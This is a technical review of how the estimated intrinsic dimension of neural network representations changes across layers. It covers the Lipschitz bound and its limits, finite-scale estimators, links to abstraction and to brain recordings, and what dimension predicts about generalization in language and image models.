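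Self-attention weights the tokens' vectors using products of activations, so its output can change faster and faster as the activations grow, and no single factor bounds this rate of change for all inputs. Schulte and Rügamer therefore restrict the theorem to bounded inputs, on which self-attention is Lipschitz. Pixel values are bounded, so the restriction matters little for images. It is unnecessary for the pointwise dimension, because the proof involves only small balls around one point, and self-attention is smooth enough to be Lipschitz near every point.

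The choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model is another exception on their list, but it doesn't raise the dimension. Two almost identical vectors can go to different experts and end up far apart, which no Lipschitz map allows. These jumps only cut the set of representations into pieces. The same experts handle every vector within a piece, so no piece gains dimensions, and neither does the whole set.

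A layer that adds fresh random noise can raise the true dimension, because its output is no longer a function of its input. Most networks add no noise after training.

The theorem also holds when the data lie on several separate manifolds. Suppose photographs of cats form a 30-dimensional manifold and photographs of cars form a 40-dimensional one. The pointwise dimension is defined at each point, so it cannot rise above 30 for the cats or above 40 for the cars. The Hausdorff dimension of the two together cannot rise above 40. Estimates for single ImageNet categories also rise in the early layers, so a mixture of manifolds does not remove the conflict with the theorem.

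### Single tokens and averages

The theorem compares a layer's output with its complete input. Studies of transformers often use only one token's vector, or the average over all tokens. This vector does not determine the corresponding vector at the next layer, because attention brings in information from the other tokens. The true dimension of these vectors can therefore rise with depth.

For example, the class token of a vision transformer is the same for every image before the first block, so its dimension there is zero. After the block, its dimension is normally positive. The theorem still limits this dimension to that of the images, but not to that of the class token one layer earlier.

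Schulte and Rügamer treat rising estimates in transformers as violations of the theorem, although they measured class tokens and last tokens. A rise for class tokens does not contradict the theorem, but a rise in convolutional networks clearly does when the sample uses all of a layer's activations, as in the profiles of Ansuini and colleagues. For last tokens of text, the conflict with the theorem depends on a different argument.

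### Why text has dimension zero

Because a language model has a finite vocabulary, its possible inputs and their representations form countable sets, meaning that one could list their members one by one. Any countable set has Hausdorff dimension zero, because one can cover its points with pieces so tiny that the sum of their diameters, raised to any positive power, is as small as one likes. For the pointwise dimension, take a vector $y$ that occurs with some probability $c > 0$. Every ball around $y$ contains $y$ itself and so holds at least that probability. For small $r$ this gives

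$$0 \;\le\; \frac{\log \mu(B(y,r))}{\log r} \;\le\; \frac{\log c}{\log r} \;\longrightarrow\; 0$$

This proof works for any function of the text, continuous or not, and for single tokens as well as whole layers. The true dimension is zero at every layer of every language model, so a rise or fall in the measured dimension across layers can't be a change in the true dimension.

In practice, no estimator could detect this zero. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ possible passages of 20 tokens, so a sample of 10,000 is far too sparse to show the gaps between possible passages.

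Schulte and Rügamer do not extend the result to images. They argue that one scene can change smoothly into another, whereas nothing lies between two words, and that rounding brightness to a fixed set of pixel values is only a side effect of recording. But the network receives the rounded values. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 of them, usually with 256 levels each, so the number of possible photographs is finite. Whether images have a positive dimension therefore depends on whether "images" means the scenes or the files. For the files, the strict dimension is zero at every layer, as it is for text.

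A quantity that is zero at every layer can't distinguish one layer from another, so anyone who compares a language model's layers by dimension must mean some other kind of dimension.

### Dimension at a finite scale

The natural reply to the theorem is that estimators measure how the number of neighbours grows over the distances that separate actual data points. We can define this effective dimension as the exponent at a particular radius:

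$$d(x, r) = \frac{\partial \log \mu(B(x,r))}{\partial \log r}$$

The pointwise dimension is the limit of this exponent as $r$ goes to zero, if that limit exists. At any positive radius, the effective dimension can rise from one layer to the next. The inequality in the proof holds at every radius, but it compares two probabilities, not how fast they grow with $r$, so it constrains the exponents only in the limit.

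A strip 10,000 units long and 1 unit wide, like the ribbon described earlier, has different effective dimensions at different scales. A ball of radius 0.1 in the middle of the strip covers an area of $\pi r^2$, so the effective dimension at that scale is 2. A ball of radius 10 covers the full width and a length of about $2r$, so the effective dimension is close to 1. With 1,000 random points on the strip, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 5 units away, much farther than the strip is wide, and TwoNN returns about 1.1.

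Suppose the next layer shrinks the long side to 1:

$$(x, y) \;\mapsto\; (x/10{,}000,\; y)$$

The same 1,000 points now fill a square, with nearest neighbours about 0.016 apart, and TwoNN returns about 2. The map never increases a distance, so it is Lipschitz with $L = 1$, yet it nearly doubles the estimate even though the true dimension is 2 before and after.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, the source of the ribbon example, also uses it to argue that dimension cannot rise with depth for smooth manifolds, but can appear to rise when the network undoes a stretch. The paper also trains a convolutional network on the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial task in which each category generates strings of symbols through several levels of rules. The estimated dimension, which is based on how quickly neighbour distances shrink as the sample grows, falls steadily with depth.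 The paper attributes the lack of a rise to the absence of spurious or noisy directions in the artificial data. The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because the experiment does not add a stretched direction to see whether a rise appears.

A similar distinction between exact and effective dimension arises in methods that don't use neighbouring points. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) and *Learning to Compress* (2024) use the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input change a layer's activations. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations can move. Each further layer multiplies the Jacobian by another matrix, and the product of two matrices cannot have a higher rank than either of them, so the rank cannot rise with depth.

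For convenience, both papers count only the singular values above a cutoff $\epsilon$. A singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches one of its main directions. The count can rise even when the rank stays the same. If the singular values are 1 and 0.001 and the cutoff is 0.01, the rank is 2 but the count is 1. If the next layer enlarges the second direction by a factor of 100, its singular value becomes 0.1 and the count rises to 2. Unlike TwoNN, this count also changes when a layer enlarges all its activations equally.

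The reply rebuts the claim that rising profiles are mere error. It also matches the proposal by Facco and colleagues that TwoNN should count the directions of substantial variation and ignore the tiny ones. But an effective dimension has no meaning without a scale, and the same neighbour rank can correspond to different scales in different layers. In the example, the nearest neighbour is five strip widths away before the map and less than a fiftieth of a width away after it. A difference in estimated dimension between two layers may therefore come from a change in what the estimator can resolve.

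### What drives the profiles

Schulte and Rügamer accept that profiles so similar across independently trained networks must reflect something real, and they looked for the cause. They used GRIDE at six scales to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last-token representations of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models. The table shows how five other quantities changed across the layers. It omits the last layer, where a final normalization drastically alters the vectors.

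| Quantity | Change with depth |
|---|---|
| Distances to neighbours | Grow, by similar amounts for near and far neighbours in the early layers |
| Layer width | Constant at 4,096 |
| Average cosine similarity between prompts | Nearly constant, at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia |
| Length of the vectors | Grows, closely following the neighbour distances |
| Spectral entropy | Rises in the early layers and then falls, like the estimated dimension |

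As in convolutional networks, the distances to neighbouring points grow by similar amounts, which brings their ratios closer to 1 and raises the estimate. In later layers, the farther neighbours move away slightly faster than the nearer ones, and the estimate falls. Width and cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) change too little to explain these changes in the estimate.

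Schulte and Rügamer consider the growing length of the vectors very likely to be what drives the distances. But longer vectors alone cannot raise the estimates, because uniform scaling leaves the distance ratios unchanged. Their cosine result makes the problem worse. Two vectors of length $R$ with cosine similarity $c$ are

$$R\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

apart, so if $c$ stays constant while $R$ grows, the distance grows in proportion to $R$. This is what uniform scaling would produce, and it predicts a flat profile. The published cosine similarities are averages over all pairs of prompts, however, and nearest neighbours are unusual pairs. Measuring the cosine similarity of neighbours alone would show whether their angles change.

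In convolutional networks, the vectors mostly get shorter with depth, which Schulte and Rügamer attribute to narrowing layers, yet the dimension estimates still rise and then fall. This is further evidence that the length of the vectors does not explain the rise.

Another possible cause is that vectors in the same layer differ in length, since short vectors tend to become the neighbours of many others. Huang and colleagues included such differences in their artificial 70-dimensional data, and an estimator that compares neighbour distances with those in simulated samples still gave an estimate of 71.2 dimensions. Unequal lengths therefore need not distort a distance-based estimate much, although this test used a corrected estimator rather than plain TwoNN.

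A layer can change the ratios by stretching some directions more than others. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.00 and 1.10, which gives a dimension estimate of 10.5 from this point alone. If the layer stretches variation in other, perpendicular directions enough to add 3 to both squared distances, the new distances are 2.00 and 2.05, and the estimate rises to about 39.

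Spectral entropy measures such changes directly, because it depends on how evenly the variance is spread over the principal components. Like TwoNN, it does not change when a layer scales all its activations equally. The exponential of the entropy is almost exactly 1 on the strip, where almost all the variance lies along the length, and 2 on the square. It changes almost exactly as the TwoNN estimate does.

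Schulte and Rügamer found that the two profiles closely match in the three language models, four convolutional networks and three vision transformers. They suggest interpreting the estimates as reflecting how variance spreads over linear directions, not as dimensions of a manifold. This interpretation avoids the conflict because entropy can rise with depth without contradicting any theorem.

The match is suggestive, but it is only a similarity between the shapes of curves, and many properties of a network change together with depth. The two quantities can also differ greatly. A closed curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if it varies equally in 100 directions. One could test whether the spread of variance causes the profile by rescaling the leading principal components of every layer to equal variance and estimating the dimension again. If the early rise disappears, the spread of variance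 probably caused it. If it remains, the cause must be something that entropy does not capture, such as how the representations fold.

### What a profile can still show

Two later papers discuss the theorem, and neither disputes it. Osman and colleagues cite it as a warning about what the estimators measure. They found the middle-layer peak at every scale and consider it a genuine property of the representations, which favours a finite-scale reading. Huang and colleagues treat profiles as evidence about both the geometry and the estimators. Two versions of their method disagreed by 100 dimensions or more at the peak, so its height is very uncertain, although several estimators agree that the dimension rises and then falls.

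Some uses of dimension estimates need only the shape of their profile across layers. Wang and colleagues describe TwoNN as an estimate of local degrees of freedom, but their method for choosing the size of experts relies on the profile having a similar shape in two model sizes and from early in training. A short trial run is then enough to choose the design, regardless of what the estimates measure.

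In a convolutional network, an early rise in the estimated dimension means that the layers have made weak directions of variation easier to detect at the distances between neighbours, not that they have created new ones. In a class token or an average over tokens, the rise may also mean that the representation has gained new information.

The theorem also implies that earlier layers have at least as many dimensions as later ones. If the peak estimate of 100 to 120 for ImageNet classifiers is a true lower bound, every earlier layer and the images themselves must have at least 100 dimensions. Estimates from raw pixels, which are usually in the tens, would then be far too low. This inference fails if folding or noise has inflated the peak estimate. Other methods also suggest that estimates for simpler images are too low. Huang and colleagues cite an estimator based on diffusion models that gave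 66 to 152 dimensions for single handwritten digits, whereas the maximum-likelihood estimator gave about 14 for the whole dataset.

Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum test, that a new estimator's estimates should not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This is a fair test for an estimator of true dimension if the sample contains complete layers, but it is weak, as they acknowledge, because an estimator that always returns 5 would pass. A stricter test would use computer-generated images with a known number of adjustable parameters, which would give the estimates a known upper limit at every layer.

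A fall in the estimate is consistent with the theorem but does not prove that the network has lost dimensions. A layer that stretches one side of a square by a factor of 10,000 lowers the estimate from 2 to about 1, although the true dimension is still 2. To check for a real loss, one could train a second network to reconstruct the earlier layer's representations from the later layer's. An exact reconstruction would mean that the later layer has at least as many dimensions as the earlier one, because the second network is also Lipschitz and cannot add any. Real reconstructions have some error, so they can only rule out the loss of variation larger than that error. A failed reconstruction is harder to interpret, since the second network may be too small or poorly trained.

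## Reading the profile as a sign of abstraction

As a working definition, a layer is more abstract than an earlier one if details of wording are harder to recover from it and syntax, meaning or category are easier to recover. In language models, this shift happens at about the depth where intrinsic dimension peaks. Cheng and colleagues find that abstract information first becomes readable at the peak, while Valeriani and colleagues find the most category information after it, where the dimension reaches a minimum. Much of this conflict comes from the different methods the two groups use to read information from a layer.

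### What probes find at the peak

Cheng and colleagues trained a separate probe on the last-token representations at every layer of their five language models. Each probe had one hidden layer of 200 units. Two probing tasks tested surface details, and three tested syntax or meaning.

| Task | What the probe has to tell | Accuracy across the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | Which of five length ranges the sentence falls in | Drops sharply from about the start of the peak |
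| Word Content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | Drops after the first few layers, tends to recover after the peak |
| Bigram Shift | Whether two adjacent words have swapped places | Reaches or nears its maximum within the peak, then stays fairly level |
| Coordination Inversion | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | Same |
| Odd Man Out | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | Same |

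With shuffled labels, the probes performed at chance, so they were not simply memorising arbitrary patterns.

OPT is the most informative of the five models because its peak comes late. Its probes for syntax and meaning also reached their best accuracy later, which suggests that the change is tied to the peak rather than to a fixed depth. Sentence length stayed readable in OPT until the peak began, but this is more simply explained by OPT's position vectors, which put the sentence's length into the last token's vector from the outset.

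Cheng and colleagues left out five other tasks. In three of them, which concern verb tense and whether the subject and object are singular or plural, the probes did almost perfectly at every layer. The researchers suspect that these probes exploited accidental regularities in the data. If the probes did not, some grammatical information is readable well before the peak.

Linear classifiers gave similar results on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and whether an online comment is toxic. Their accuracy levelled off in the layers where the dimension peaked and stayed high in later layers, although the dimension fell. A layer therefore doesn't need a high dimension to keep this information, even if a high dimension helps to extract it.

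### Comparing neighbours across layers and models

Probes test only the properties that a researcher thinks of. Information imbalance compares two sets of representations without any labels, by asking whether points that are close in one are also close in the other. Take $N$ texts and their representations in two spaces, $A$ and $B$, which may be two layers or two models. For each text $i$, find its nearest neighbour in $A$, called $n(i)$, and look up that neighbour's rank among all the neighbours of $i$ in $B$. The information imbalance is the average rank, rescaled:

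$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^B_{i,\,n(i)}$$

If the nearest neighbours are the same in both spaces, every rank is 1 and $\Delta$ is close to 0. If the spaces are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and $\Delta$ is close to 1.

The measure $\Delta$ depends on direction. Suppose $A$ contains 10,000 random points in a square and $B$ keeps only their horizontal coordinates. Points that are close in the square are also close horizontally, so $\Delta(A \to B)$ is about 0.01. Points with similar horizontal coordinates may be far apart vertically, so $\Delta(B \to A)$ is about 0.6. $A$ contains the information in $B$, but $B$ lacks the vertical coordinates, which are half of the information in $A$.

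Cheng and colleagues found that layers at the peak predict the neighbours in the first layer poorly. This shows that the peak layers no longer group texts mainly by their final word, but it doesn't show what they group them by instead. Compared with the layers around them, the peak layers also predict the neighbours in fewer of the later layers, so the neighbourhoods change again after the peak.

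The peak layers of different models, however, predict one another, even though the models differ in training data and design. For every pair of models, many values were below 0.1 where both models are at their peak, which for 10,000 passages means an average rank below 500. But low values also occurred outside the peaks, so two models can agree without a high dimension. Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted the other models' neighbours better than those models predicted theirs.

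### Category information at the minimum

Valeriani and colleagues also use neighbours, but compare them with known categories. Their neighbourhood overlap is the average share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours that have the same label:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_i]$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of those neighbours and $y_i$ is the label of point $i$.

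For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group with similar structures and a common ancestor. Valeriani and colleagues excluded neighbours from the same family, a smaller group of close relatives, so the test required recognising distant relatives. They used 10,256 sequences from 288 superfamilies and $k=10$. In the ESM-2 models, the overlap grew steadily through the peak, reached about 0.8 on the low-dimensional plateau, then fell to about 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In ProtT5, another protein model, searching for relatives in a plateau layer instead of the last one improved accuracy by about 6% without further training.

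The image experiment used 300 ImageNet categories with 300 pictures each and $k=30$. The overlap was highest at a relative depth of about 0.4 in all three Image GPT models, with values of 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 from the smallest model to the largest, compared with about 0.003 by chance. In the two larger models, the dimension also reaches its minimum at this depth.

From these results they derive a rule for choosing a layer without labels, which is to take the first minimum after the main peak in the dimension profile. The rule can't be applied to the smallest Image GPT, whose profile has no such minimum, yet that model's overlap is highest at the same depth. A minimum can therefore mark the right layer without being what makes that layer good.

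### Why the two results differ

A trained probe can predict a label from a single direction, while nearest neighbours depend on all directions. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and $m$ other coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe can predict the label perfectly for any $m$. With 10,000 reviews and $m=2$, almost every review has the same label as its nearest neighbour. With $m=100$, only about 70% do, compared with 50% by chance, because the other coordinates largely determine which reviews are close.

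Lowering the dimension can thus raise the overlap even if the layer contains no more information about the label. This would reconcile the two findings, because abstract information would become readable by a probe at the peak but dominate the distances only after the layers had discarded other differences. In ESM-2, the overlap grows during the peak, which fits this account.

The labels also differ in kind. A superfamily is a broad category, so its members may well cluster together. But a sentence with two swapped words probably lies close to the original in most layers, so nearest neighbours would be a poor test of word order even if the model represents it well.

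Another difference is that Cheng and colleagues used last tokens, whereas Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens, which includes every word from the start. A last-token probe for a property of the whole sentence must improve as attention brings in the other words, whether or not the representations become more abstract. But this added information can't explain why sentence length and word content later become harder to decode, so it accounts for only part of the change.

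The difference between text and other data seems less important. In a preliminary test on Llama-2-70B, Valeriani and colleagues found that sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first minimum of the profile, 30% of the way through the network. Cheng and colleagues tried using neighbourhood overlap to compare layers of language models, but could not interpret the results. A more decisive experiment would apply both probes and nearest neighbours to both last tokens and averages, using the same labels and model.

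### Sentence structure and multiple-choice answers

If the peak reflects sentence analysis, sentences that need more of it should have a higher dimension at the peak. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* tests this in six language models with three contrasts, each between a simpler and a harder type of sentence.

| Simpler | Harder | Where the harder type has a higher dimension |
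|---|---|---|
| "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" | The same with "that" in place of "and" | From within or just before the peak to the last layers |
| "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" | "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" | Mostly before the peak; then the gap closes or, in four models, reverses |
| "The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold" | The same with "friend" in place of "boy", so that either person may have given birth | At most layers, by a small margin |

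The first contrast supports the link best. Its sentences differ only in the words that join their clauses (four per sentence in the main experiment), so vocabulary and length can't explain the gap. From about the peak onward, the nested sentences also predicted the neighbours of the joined ones better than the reverse in five of the six models. This makes sense, because "babbling that the politicians are doubting" also specifies what the blacksmith is babbling about.

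The other two contrasts show that harder sentences do not always stand out at the peak. The reversal in the second may come from using the last token, which lies inside the nested clause only in the simpler sentences. The study also repeated the probing experiment, and accuracy was again highest near the peak, including in its three new models.

Joshi and colleagues studied a later step, choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question. At each layer, they applied the model's output step to the last token's vector and checked whether the correct answer ranked first. For science and mathematics questions, the sharpest rise in accuracy always followed the peak in the dimension of the MLP outputs. For questions about cause and effect, accuracy rose as the dimension fell from its peak. When Pythia models solved arithmetic problems, accuracy began to rise just after the dimension of the residual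 stream reached a minimum.

These results fit the idea that a model first analyses the text and then prepares its output. But the output step can decode an answer only once it is in the form that the last layer uses. An earlier layer may already contain the answer in another form, which a trained probe could detect.

### Brain recordings

Language models' representations can also predict the brain activity of people who hear the same words, and the middle layers predict it best. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, asked whether intrinsic dimension explains which layers predict well. They used functional MRI scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. For every layer of three OPT models and one Pythia model, they fitted a linear model to predict the activity at each small location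 in the brain from the layer's last-token representations.

The accuracy of brain predictions closely followed the estimated dimension across layers, with average correlations of 0.85 to 0.96. The number of principal components that explain 99% of the variance gave almost the same correlations, so the result does not depend on a nonlinear estimator. In OPT-1.3B, brain prediction was best at layer 17. From there on, brain prediction got worse, while the next word became much easier to predict from the layers.

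Two curves that both rise and then fall with depth tend to be correlated, whatever their cause. Changes during training are therefore better evidence that intrinsic dimension is linked to how well a layer predicts brain activity. In Pythia-6.9B, the layer with the highest dimension changed during training and settled at layer 13, which was also the best layer for predicting brain activity.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* extends the comparison to speech models and to electrode recordings from nine people. The layer with the highest dimension was usually the layer that best predicted brain activity or one next to it, and was never more than five layers away. Over all layers of the nine models, the rank correlation between dimension and brain prediction was 0.72 for MRI and 0.43 for electrodes. How well a layer predicts the next word explained brain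 prediction much less well. The smaller of two WavLM speech models was an exception to the link with dimension. Its correlation for MRI was −0.14, and its match with the brain came mostly from simple properties of sound.

Results for vision are closer to those of Valeriani and colleagues. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* reports an experiment in which eight people looked at 906 photographs and researchers predicted activity in their visual areas from captions they never saw. In the two best models, both tuned to represent the meaning of whole texts, prediction was most accurate immediately after the last high-dimensional phase, and agreement with human judgments of picture similarity also peaked there. The brain predictions came from a trained linear model, so an advantage for layers after the peak is not unique to nearest-neighbour tests.

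Even within one brain, the best-matching layer can depend on the region. In a comparison of which pictures a model and a brain region represent as similar, areas that respond to faces and bodies matched layers soon after the high-dimensional phase, while areas that respond to places matched much later layers.

### Whether dimension causes abstraction

No experiment has directly set the dimension of a layer in a language model and then measured abstraction. The closest experiments either change something else or raise dimension outside a trained model.

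*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next word. For the joined and nested clauses, removing a layer at the peak changed more predictions than removing its neighbours in four of six models. The other two contrasts showed no such effect. This is evidence that the peak layers are important for nested sentences, but removing a layer removes all of its computation, so the effect can't be attributed to its dimension alone.

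*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* trained layer 9 of the smaller WavLM model to predict MRI recordings. After this change in the training goal, brain prediction improved, probes could recover more information about meaning, and the intrinsic dimension rose, as one would expect if richer content raises the dimension.

The researchers also raised dimension without any learning, by giving each word a random vector and passing it through random wave-like functions. Brain prediction improved slightly with dimension but levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04, even at dimensions above 150. Layers of trained models had lower dimensions but correlations above 0.1. High dimension alone is clearly not enough to predict brain activity well, and the researchers conclude that it is a symptom of learning rich features. They also call it necessary, but the experiment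 doesn't test that, because it never lowers the dimension of a layer that predicts brain activity well.

The correlations are consistent with at least three explanations. Computing many abstract features may raise the dimension, as the WavLM result suggests. A high dimension may make those features easier to compute. Or both may have a common cause, such as context reaching the last token, which lets texts differ in more ways and gives probes more information to decode.

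Cheng and colleagues propose constraining the dimension of different layers to find out. One could train otherwise identical models, some with a narrow bottleneck at the usual peak and others with the same bottleneck elsewhere, and compare their probe accuracy. A drop in accuracy would still need careful interpretation, since a bottleneck may discard information that the probe needs.

### Choosing a layer

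With enough labelled examples, the best method is to train a probe on every layer and compare the layers on held-out data. The dimension profile is useful when labels are scarce or when testing every layer would take too much compute.

For nearest-neighbour search or clustering by broad category, the first minimum after the main peak is a good starting point, especially with averaged vectors. If the low stretch is a long plateau, any layer well inside it should work. For a classifier that will be trained later, the end of the peak is a reasonable choice, because abstract information is already readable there and usually stays readable in later layers. Tasks that depend on exact wording need earlier layers. The last layer is rarely the best default for these uses.

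The profile is a better guide to choosing a layer than a fixed depth. A layer 40% of the way through the network works well for Image GPT, but in OPT-6.7B it comes before the main peak begins. The profile should be measured on the same kind of vector and input that the application uses, and a minimum that disappears at a different scale is not a good basis for choosing a layer. If the profile has no clear minimum, or has several, testing a few layers at and after the peak on a small labelled set can help choose between them.

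## Predicting generalization from dimension

A network generalizes well if it is accurate on inputs it did not see during training. Statistical theory explains why data of low intrinsic dimension should take fewer examples to learn, and image models with a low-dimensional last layer usually make fewer errors on new images. In the middle layers of language models, higher dimension may instead accompany better performance, since dimension tends to peak earlier, and perhaps higher, in better models.

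### Why low-dimensional data need fewer examples

Suppose we want to learn a function from $n$ examples whose labels contain random errors. One simple method is to divide the region where the data lie into cells of width $h$ and predict, in each cell, the average label of its examples. If the function's slope is bounded, the function varies within a cell by an amount proportional to $h$, which adds about $h^2$ to the squared error. The average is also noisy. A $d$-dimensional set takes about $h^{-d}$ cells, so each cell holds about $n h^d$ examples, and averaging them leaves a squared error of about $1/(n h^d)$. Apart from constants, the total is

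$$h^2 + \frac{1}{n h^d}$$

Smaller cells reduce the first term but increase the second. The two balance at $h = n^{-1/(2+d)}$, where the error is about $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. Cells without data do not add to the error, so $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, not the number of coordinates in each example.

For smoother functions, better methods reach a faster rate:

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

Here $s$ is the smoothness. A function with $s=1$ has a bounded slope, and one with $s=2$ also has a slope that changes at a bounded rate. No method can beat this rate on every function of smoothness $s$. Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, trace the formula to work by Stone in 1982, where $d$ was the number of inputs. Later work used the intrinsic dimension instead. Kohler, Langer and Reif (2021), in *Estimation of a regression function on a manifold*,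 proved that fully connected networks learn at a rate that depends on the dimension of the manifold, not the number of inputs. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) cites several similar results, including one that does not require a smooth manifold.

To halve the squared error, we need $2^{1+d/(2s)}$ times as many examples.

| Dimension $d$ | Factor for $s=1$ | Factor for $s=2$ |
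|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 11 |
| 20 | 2,048 | 64 |
| 3,072 (pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image) | about $10^{463}$ | about $10^{231}$ |

Doubling the smoothness helps as much as halving the dimension, so a low dimension is only one way for a problem to be easy.

Real data rarely lie exactly on a low-dimensional set, but Nagler and Langer's theorem on how closely a network can approximate a function only requires the data to look $d$-dimensional down to a scale set by the desired accuracy. If noise moves every point of a $d$-dimensional set by up to $\delta$, the data may fill the whole space. But as the boxes used to cover the data shrink, the number needed still grows as it would for a $d$-dimensional set, as long as the boxes are at least $3\delta$ wide.

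### How hard a dataset is to learn

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope and colleagues found that networks learn image datasets of lower dimension more easily. Real datasets differ in many other ways, so they also created images with a generator whose number of input variables they could set, which let them change the dimension without changing the number of pixels. For language models, Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a dataset's dimension correlates with how easily a model adapts to it.

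A bound by Konz and Mazurowski, which Mordacq and colleagues restate for a network's representations, suggests why the dimension alone may not settle the matter. Assume that the network fits all $N$ training examples exactly, so that its loss on them is zero. A new example lies about $N^{-1/d}$ from the nearest training example. If the loss grows by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the loss on the new example is at most about

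$$K\,N^{-1/d}$$

A low dimension shrinks the second factor, but $K$ can differ greatly between tasks. In *Pre-processing and Compression*, the medical datasets had a lower average peak dimension (21) than the natural ones (29). This doesn't necessarily make them easier to learn, because a faint shadow can change a diagnosis while hardly changing the scan, which makes $K$ large. Konz and Mazurowski warn that the link between geometry and generalization differs between natural and medical images, so a dimension from one domain is a poor guide to difficulty in another.

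### The last hidden layer of image classifiers

The best-known evidence comes from *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. Ansuini and colleagues ran TwoNN on the last hidden layer of their 14 ImageNet classifiers, using about 2,000 training images from all categories. They compared the estimates with top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct category is not among the network's top five predictions. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Their correlation with the error was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

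These correlations are high, but they come from few networks. The 95% confidence intervals would run from 0.82 to 0.98 for all 14 networks and from 0.85 to 0.999 for the ResNets if the networks were independent, but they are not, since eight of the 14 are versions of VGG.

Architecture is a confound. Within each family, deeper networks had lower error and lower dimension, so depth could cause both. The two ResNets with the highest errors also have 512 units in the last hidden layer, while the other three have 2,048. AlexNet, the oldest and shallowest network, is at the high end of both error and dimension, which strengthens the overall correlation.

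A subtler problem is that the dimension might predict test error only because it reflects training error, which anyone with the training data can measure directly. Ansuini and colleagues measured the dimension on training images. A network that fits these images closely pulls each category's representations together, which may lower the estimate, and it will probably make fewer errors on test images too. A better test would compare networks with equal training accuracy, or check whether the dimension predicts the gap between training and test error.

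The training method may also affect both dimension and generalization. Recanatesi and colleagues found that noisier gradients lower the dimension of late layers. If the noise also improves generalization through a separate mechanism, low dimension and good generalization will correlate even though neither causes the other.

### Random and wrong labels

Changing the labels avoids some of these confounds, because the network and the images stay the same. Ansuini and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST, so that nothing a network learned from them could help on new images. Their small network still reached zero training error, but the intrinsic dimension of its representations no longer fell towards the output, as it had with the true labels. It grew considerably in the second half of the network and, in the output layer, almost reached the limit set by the layer's ten units.

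This result rules out training accuracy as the whole explanation, since the network fit the training set perfectly and the dimension was still high. The dimension may be high because the network can no longer treat similar images alike. Two nearly identical 3s may need different outputs, so the late layers have to keep the small differences between them.

In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied the milder and more realistic case in which some labels are wrong. They trained a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 5-layer network on MNIST, first with correct labels and then with 40% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. During training, they estimated the local dimension in the second-to-last layer by applying a version of the Levina-Bickel formula to ten batches of 128 test images.

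With correct labels, the dimension fell while test accuracy rose, until both levelled off. With wrong labels, the dimension also fell at first, though not as far, then rose again, and test accuracy dropped. The same happened in two other networks, including a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

Ma and colleagues attribute the climb to mislabelled images. Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label "truck". As the network learns this label, it moves the photograph's representation towards those of the trucks, where it is an outlier. Outliers raise the Levina-Bickel estimate even if the truck representations lie on a low-dimensional set. The climb may therefore reflect new outliers rather than an increase in the dimension of the main groups. Either way, Ma and colleagues use it to detect when the network starts to memorise wrong labels, and change the loss from that point on.

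However, a rise in dimension does not always indicate overfitting. When Ansuini and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the dimension of the last hidden layer dropped and then slowly increased, but the network did not overfit substantially.

### A replication on newer image models

Mordacq and colleagues tested the relationship on 33 pretrained image models, most of them vision transformers. The models had learned without category labels, for example by comparing two altered views of a picture or matching pictures with captions. The researchers estimated the dimension of each model's final representation with a spanning tree over 50,000 images, then trained a linear classifier on the frozen representation and measured the classifier's accuracy.

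Models with a lower dimension were more accurate. The rank correlation was −0.74 on ImageNet and about −0.8 across four image collections. A dimension measured on ImageNet also predicted accuracy on other collections. Models that learned from captions deviated most from the trend.

This evidence is much broader than the evidence from 14 convolutional networks, but it has a similar confound, because the comparison does not hold size fixed and the larger models in several families are more accurate. Mordacq and colleagues also trained small sets of models that shared an architecture and differed only in settings such as the learning rate. For each set, they picked the model with the lowest dimension. The table compares that model's ImageNet accuracy with that of the model with the highest effective rank (the exponential of the entropy of the singular values).

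| Training method and network | Worst and best accuracy in the set | Lowest dimension | Highest effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5%–69.1% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| DINO, small vision transformer | 48.4%–69.1% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
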